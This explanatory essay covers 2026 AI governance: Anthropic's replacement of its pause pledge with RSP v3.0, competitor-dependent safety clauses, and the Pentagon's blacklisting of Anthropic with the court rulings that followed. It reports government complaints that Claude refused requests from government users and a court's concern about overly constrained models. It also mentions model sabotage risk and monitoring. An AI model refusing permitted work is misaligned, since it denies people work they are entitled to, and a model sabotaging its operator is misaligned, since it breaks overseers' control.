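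Matching California's text gave New York a good answer to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but the state had to give up its strictest provisions. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order. She had been seeking changes before the order, so it probably does not explain the amendments, but fear of preemption gave the states another reason to keep their laws similar.

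The order did not stop Illinois from legislating. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many were "captive to special interests". The California and Illinois laws also use preemption, preventing cities from passing their own rules on frontier models.

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections, on both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light and preferably national regulation. The group first targeted Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta funded its own groups in state politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want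 stronger AI rules.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that candidates for governor who had promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those campaigns were about data centres, so the results are weak evidence that voters wanted stricter testing of frontier models. The results do make it harder for Congress to override the states without setting a national standard, but Trump would still have to sign any bill that sets one.

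## February 2026: Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

None of the state laws required a developer to stop work when its safeguards fell short. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop on its own in that situation. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, which dropped the promise.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use in the same week. The timing looks like a coincidence, because Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that drafts of a very similar policy had been widely visible to staff for at least three months.

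### The old terms and the new

Version 3.0 left the safeguards that Anthropic already had in place and withdrew its promises about later, harder ones. The main differences, most of which Williams and Freund set out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are these:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | No general promise, but a delay in two situations |
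| Theft of a model by a state | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do all of an entry-level researcher's work | Work on security and monitoring, once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| A rival without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and may have to raise them if rivals are careful |

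Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research at a convenient time. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, had not reached the standard of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped that standard. Some of the analysis continued, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

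The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's commitments for itself are fairly modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, the safety level it activated in May 2025, to guard against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help expert teams make something far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic will extend those protections to more uses and advise governments. If a model is in a position to sabotage the company that runs it, Anthropic promises to describe the risk and how it is monitored.

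The policy's recommendations to the industry are much more demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor malicious insiders could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. To guard against insiders, the policy suggests controls that would bind even the company's chief executive. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

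### Goals, reports and outside review

Two new documents partly replace the pledge. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals. Anthropic distinguishes these from "hard commitments" and grades itself on them. On 19 February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. The deadline was January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of bounties.

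This is a real, early result, though Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. Other goals were easier to meet, such as launching ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic had met that goal by April, and then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

The second new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all released models, as well as internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too, and Anthropic must compare itself with those rivals and say what it has done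 to promote regulation.

Anthropic must have an outsider review the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the Trust decides whether the cuts are that severe. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text, must not have a financial interest in the company, and may publish criticism.

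### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

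Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test, because AI systems have to make two years' worth of normal improvement in one. If they normally improve ninefold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
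| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A close competitor is careless, or nobody can tell | No duty to delay |

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if it and three rivals are all close to automating research, two of the rivals have excellent safeguards, and nobody outside the third knows what safeguards it has. If Anthropic instead leads by a year, it must wait until it can make its case, but that duty ends when a rival catches up, even though the model is no safer. Neither promise covers a model that could help someone make a pathogen but could not automate research.

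Under another clause, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could copy it at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. The clause comes close to making that idea policy, but only for the kind of precaution that companies were already willing to copy.

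Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside review, giving the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

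### Anthropic's assessment of its plan

Anthropic published an assessment of its original plan alongside the rewrite. It thought the RSP had succeeded in pushing its own staff to build better safeguards and in encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks, whose principles then influenced laws in California, New York and Europe. It was less satisfied with the thresholds, which it had hoped would persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived.

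Anthropic's tests have not settled how much its models raise the risk of biological weapons. The company says its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because a model can answer questions about biology without being much help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did the laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

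Anthropic added the safeguards despite this uncertainty. That protected its own models, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking competitors to accept the same burden.

Anthropic had two other reasons for giving up the pledge. Governments were moving slowly, and federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards were also beyond what any company could build alone. The research organisation RAND says that the highest level on its security scale, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

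The change stems from what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Anthropic must have known most of it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Williams and Freund also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for rules that bind everyone. Its record is mixed, since it endorsed California's SB 53 but neither of the two state bills that would have barred dangerous releases.

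### The incentive to find a model safe

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason for it. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause, perhaps for years, if it declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, so it was under pressure to conclude that no model had. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted its risk assessments to be free of that pressure. He also argued that nobody knew enough to write good binding rules years in advance, and that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look alarmist and help its rivals.

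Later events support him to some extent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the American securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this claim on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In documentation dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that its newest model had not itself met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Declaring that the threshold had been met could have stopped the company's work under the old policy, but the new one mainly called for security projects, closer monitoring and more reporting, so Anthropic could be frank with much less risk to its work. However, Zinner found no announcement beyond the filing.

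Outside review was also useful, because without METR the public would not have known how close Anthropic was to this threshold. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed its changes to the threshold and put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version of the relevant section and thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

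Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had no obvious duty to do so. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had the clear lead that the appendix requires. The delay is evidence against the view that a company will never slow down without a binding pledge, though six weeks is much shorter than the pauses that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

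### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some policies before version 3.0 had already made a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. Anthropic said in the second version of the RSP, from October 2024, that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

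OpenAI added a more detailed clause in April 2025. It may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and stay more protective than the rival.

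The wording matters most when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards high unless it has proof that a rival is careless. Anthropic now has to match its rivals only if it has proof that they are careful, so it can carry on without that proof.

In a hypothetical example, three developers have each promised to protect their models against theft by states. Each then makes its promise conditional on the other two providing the same protection. They all keep their word whether all three install the protection or none does, since each can wait for the others. The common standard can therefore fall from full protection to none without anyone breaking a promise or undercutting a rival.

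A clause that lets companies match each other can also cause a slower decline if they underestimate each other. Suppose two developers both have safeguards worth 100 points, but much of the work is secret, so each sees only 90% of what the other has. Each lowers its own safeguards to match what it sees, so both fall to 90. At the next revision both fall to 81, and after seven revisions they are below 48, although neither meant to be less careful than the other.

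OpenAI's rule about staying ahead of the rival would help here if the margin were large enough. If both companies aim to be 5% above what they see of each other's safeguards, their safeguards still weaken by 5.5% at each revision. The decline stops only when the margin is more than about 11%, which is enough to cancel the error. Letting outside reviewers see the secret part of the safeguards would address the error itself, as would allowing a company to relax its safeguards only on firm evidence, which OpenAI's clause requires.

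A minimum standard also helps, because a company cannot follow its rivals below it. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections sets such a minimum, though its board could remove it. The surest remedy is a legal minimum that applies to everyone. Anthropic writes that, ideally, third parties would judge every frontier developer's case for safety, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

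Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Version 3.0 cannot have started this, since Anthropic, then Google DeepMind, then OpenAI had already written clauses about competitors into their earlier policies. But Anthropic's pledge had been the firmest, and without it critics had no stricter pledge to compare the others with.

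### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic could always change the policy on its own, as long as its board approved the change and the company published it first. But in the first version, Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened that exception to cover carelessness by rivals.

Anthropic did not claim in 2026 that either exception applied. On the exception for rivals, version 3.1 describes a world in which careless developers race ahead of one that has paused, and says "this situation has not yet arisen". The company instead used its ordinary power to rewrite the document, which broke none of the document's rules. Readers of the first version still had good reason to be surprised, because it had said to expect a loosening of this size only in an emergency.

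Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP "binds them to a mast", according to Mowshowitz. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once quoted the pledge to rebuke a critic who had called the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, but it would have given little reassurance to someone deciding whether to trust the company.

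Habryka is a long-standing critic and was recalling private conversations, but Thomas largely supports his account. Thomas wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky, who both men think was consistent, also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

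Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression. He said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but doubted that it had made regulation less likely, since its supporters had wanted to turn it into law.

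Hardly anyone in this debate wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to drop it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to act on the pledge. But he thought the change would make later agreements harder, both among developers and with governments, and that Anthropic should now say what it intends and stop using the word "committed". Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

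Chris Painter of METR worried more about what the change implied for everyone else. He told TIME, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the new emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were meant to set off that alarm, but if Anthropic is right about biology, they could not do so reliably, because nobody could tell when a model had crossed one.

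Anthropic seems to have kept to the text of its pledge but broken an assurance that its staff had given many times. This matters for the race to the top as well as for the company's reputation, because a pledge to pause can influence a rival or a legislature only if they believe it. The text alone never gave them much reason to believe it, since Anthropic could withdraw the pledge.

Amodei made a looser promise in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" and that he believed AI could be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no threshold or test to this promise, so whether Anthropic stops depends entirely on what its leaders believe at the time.

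## 2026: The Pentagon and limits on the use of AI models

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to remove its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. A race to the top in usage policies would require other developers to insist on similar limits, but this dispute gave them a strong reason not to.

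### From a special policy to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history of the American government's use of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems can kill without human oversight.

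Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon did not treat them as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

According to Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). This meant any legal use, without further limits set by the supplier. The demand came up in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz called the Pentagon's wording highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any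 lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Their emails stayed respectful, but the dispute was also public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the talks.

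That month the military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Al Jazeera, cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that Michael did not name. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

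At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding under procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

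At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his announcement would have barred a firm that supplied food to an army base from paying for Claude to help with its accounts.

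The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two laws. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language, but they never signed a deal.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed in practice about unclear cases.

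People could reasonably disagree about whether a warship that has to fire on an incoming aircraft within seconds is engaged in autonomous warfare, or whether an agency that searches a large database for a foreign spy's American contacts is conducting mass surveillance. A commander would not want the answer to depend on how Anthropic interprets its own policy. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic had offered exceptions to be flexible, but officers in the middle of a battle may not have time to call.

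The Pentagon also feared that Claude itself would refuse requests. Anthropic trains its models to decline some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted in September that Claude had more than once turned down requests from government users. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a similar point about "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026).

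The government repeatedly cited a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the episode is weak evidence about the version built for national security. Still, a single refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, and testing for every situation a soldier might face is hard.

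This argument does not fit the contract dispute very well. Signing the Pentagon's clause would have removed two sentences from a policy without changing Claude's training. Anthropic could also have kept both limits in the contract and supplied a model that never refused anything. The government's lawyers told Lin that the risk of Anthropic secretly altering a model existed "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the terms.

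### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A hypothetical model that identified targets correctly 99% of the time would still get about 100 wrong in 10,000 decisions. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. A manufacturer that refuses to approve its product for a use in which it has not been shown to be safe is doing ordinary safety engineering, which the AI Now researchers accuse AI companies of neglecting. But this objection would no longer apply once models became reliable enough.

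The reason for the surveillance limit would not lapse so easily. Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds a billion separate records about Americans, far more than its staff could read. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. If no law forbids this, the clause on lawful uses permits it, and Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance would not apply.

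This is a good argument for a new law, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should write it. Anthropic answered that it was not preventing the Pentagon from doing anything, since the Pentagon could buy a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin agreed when she blocked the government's measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

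Replacing Claude was harder than this suggests. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A customer that depends on a product during a war has good reason to want few conditions on its use, and to leave a supplier that insists on them. That doesn't explain why companies that don't use Claude for military work should have to stop using it too.

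### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, with Judge Neomi Rao joining Katsas and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026).

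| | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
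| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin's case was largely about whether Anthropic might sabotage Claude. A four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unchallenged evidence that it cannot change a model or shut it down after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that a future version might have hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. In Lin's view, that left only the claim that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, and she found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

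According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could itself constrain the Pentagon's operations. The court did not need to find that Anthropic was an adversary or could access a model after delivery. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks has manipulated it, even if it does so openly and means well, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

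By the same logic, a truck maker that openly fits a speed limiter would be manipulating the truck, just like a saboteur who cuts its brakes. That reading seems too broad. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items, which here include sabotage and data theft. The majority argues more persuasively that Congress wrote "any person", so a supplier does not have to be an enemy to pose a risk.

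The broad reading would also cover every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that this reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is needed for national security, but it would have wide discretion over which of several similar suppliers to exclude.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo gives some support to both positions. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and again when it sought a role in approving operations. He then complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation.

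Lin gave the most weight to the complaint about the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also thought it inconsistent to call a company a threat to security a few days after threatening to compel its services as essential. The inconsistency argument is less persuasive if Hegseth wanted a supplier without conditions, because he could have pursued that goal either by forcing Anthropic to drop its limits or by excluding it.

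The D.C. Circuit's majority instead emphasised the contract term that Anthropic had refused. It found that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The same three judges had already named Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation when they declined to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

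The courts may have differed partly because Lin also ruled on Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A dispute over one contract explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it hardly explains why the housing finance regulator would too. Even so, the two courts drew different conclusions about the designation itself from much the same evidence.

Their views on procedure follow from how they saw the risk. A hearing would have mattered if the Pentagon mainly feared remote sabotage, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access. That explanation would have changed little if the problem was how Anthropic trains Claude and what it refuses to sign, so the D.C. Circuit could treat the missing procedural steps as harmless.

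### The request for a rehearing

The rulings left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic's other business. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance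 (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the ruling, which was the first on how a little-tested law applies to AI models that the Pentagon wants to use widely.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But Lotshaw (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that the full court has since declined to revisit a ruling that let the Trump administration expand fast-track deportations. Four judges said that new government disclosures had made the facts of that case out of date, so it is a weak guide to Anthropic's. Anthropic's petition appeared to be still pending in early December.

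Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Neither restriction is among the two that Anthropic says it kept, and Lin found that it had agreed to drop most of the others. If Michael was describing older terms, his complaint does not explain why the talks failed. The Pentagon's case would be stronger if Anthropic had kept more limits than it told the courts, but the undisputed facts in Lin's order do not support this.

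### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic had refused to accept the "all lawful purposes" wording.

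OpenAI (2026) nevertheless claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and listed three red lines. Sam Altman highlighted bans on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. He said that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy" (TechYes, 2026). Limits that match existing law and policy add little where the law has a gap, which was Anthropic's worry about surveillance. They may still help deter the Pentagon from ignoring its own rules, since doing so would also breach a contract.

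OpenAI's technical controls look stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs the safety software itself. It says it can check whether the Pentagon crosses the red lines and can update the classifiers that screen for violations. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. But a model in the cloud could still help choose targets, and a classifier may not recognise surveillance when an analyst breaks the work into many ordinary requests.

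OpenAI's arrangement also gives a supplier continuing control over a system the military depends on. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", this control would seem to count as manipulation at least as much as Claude's trained refusals do. The Pentagon accepted it anyway, so it was probably less troubled by a supplier's technical control than by a supplier claiming the right to forbid a lawful use.

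In an internal message that The Information published on 4 March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If Anthropic had accepted them, the dispute could have ended, but the clause on lawful uses would also have become the industry standard.

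Hegseth's January order applied to any contract for AI services, so Google and xAI faced the same demand in their new contracts. Both continued to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's remark that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that neither company had resisted much by February.

In March, OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. This protest was much smaller than the one over Project Maven, and the employees were asking judges to protect a competitor rather than asking their own employer to give up a contract.

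### What it costs to refuse

In the earlier example with two developers, suppose that a large buyer penalises careful firms by 0.6. The premium for care shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1 from going fast. If its rival is careful, a firm earns 3.9 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, the firm earns 0.9 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Both firms therefore go fast, although their engineers and customers value care as much as before. Any penalty above 0.5 has this effect.

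The lost Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's penalty, as the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to it by August 2025. Anthropic estimated that the measures as a whole could reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures while asking a court for help, so it had reason to emphasise the damage.

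The court rulings matter a lot to rivals deciding whether to refuse similar terms. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.6 penalty comes from lost military sales and 0.4 from other customers who leave out of fear. If a court prevents the loss of other customers, the careful firm keeps a premium of 1.3, and being careful is worthwhile again. Lin's injunction did roughly this for Anthropic, although it took a month and the government has appealed.

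Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told Lin that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A cautious contractor might drop Claude anyway, because the next announcement could be just as broad and a lawsuit takes months.

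Anthropic may also have gained customers or recruits by refusing, but it is hard to tell how many. The government cited reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had not hurt its reputation. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction was already protecting the company. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17. Investors were evidently willing to buy despite the designation, but the company was growing fast, and they may have bought for reasons unrelated to its refusal. The briefs from rivals' employees show some goodwill among engineers, but signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, so they are weak evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit.

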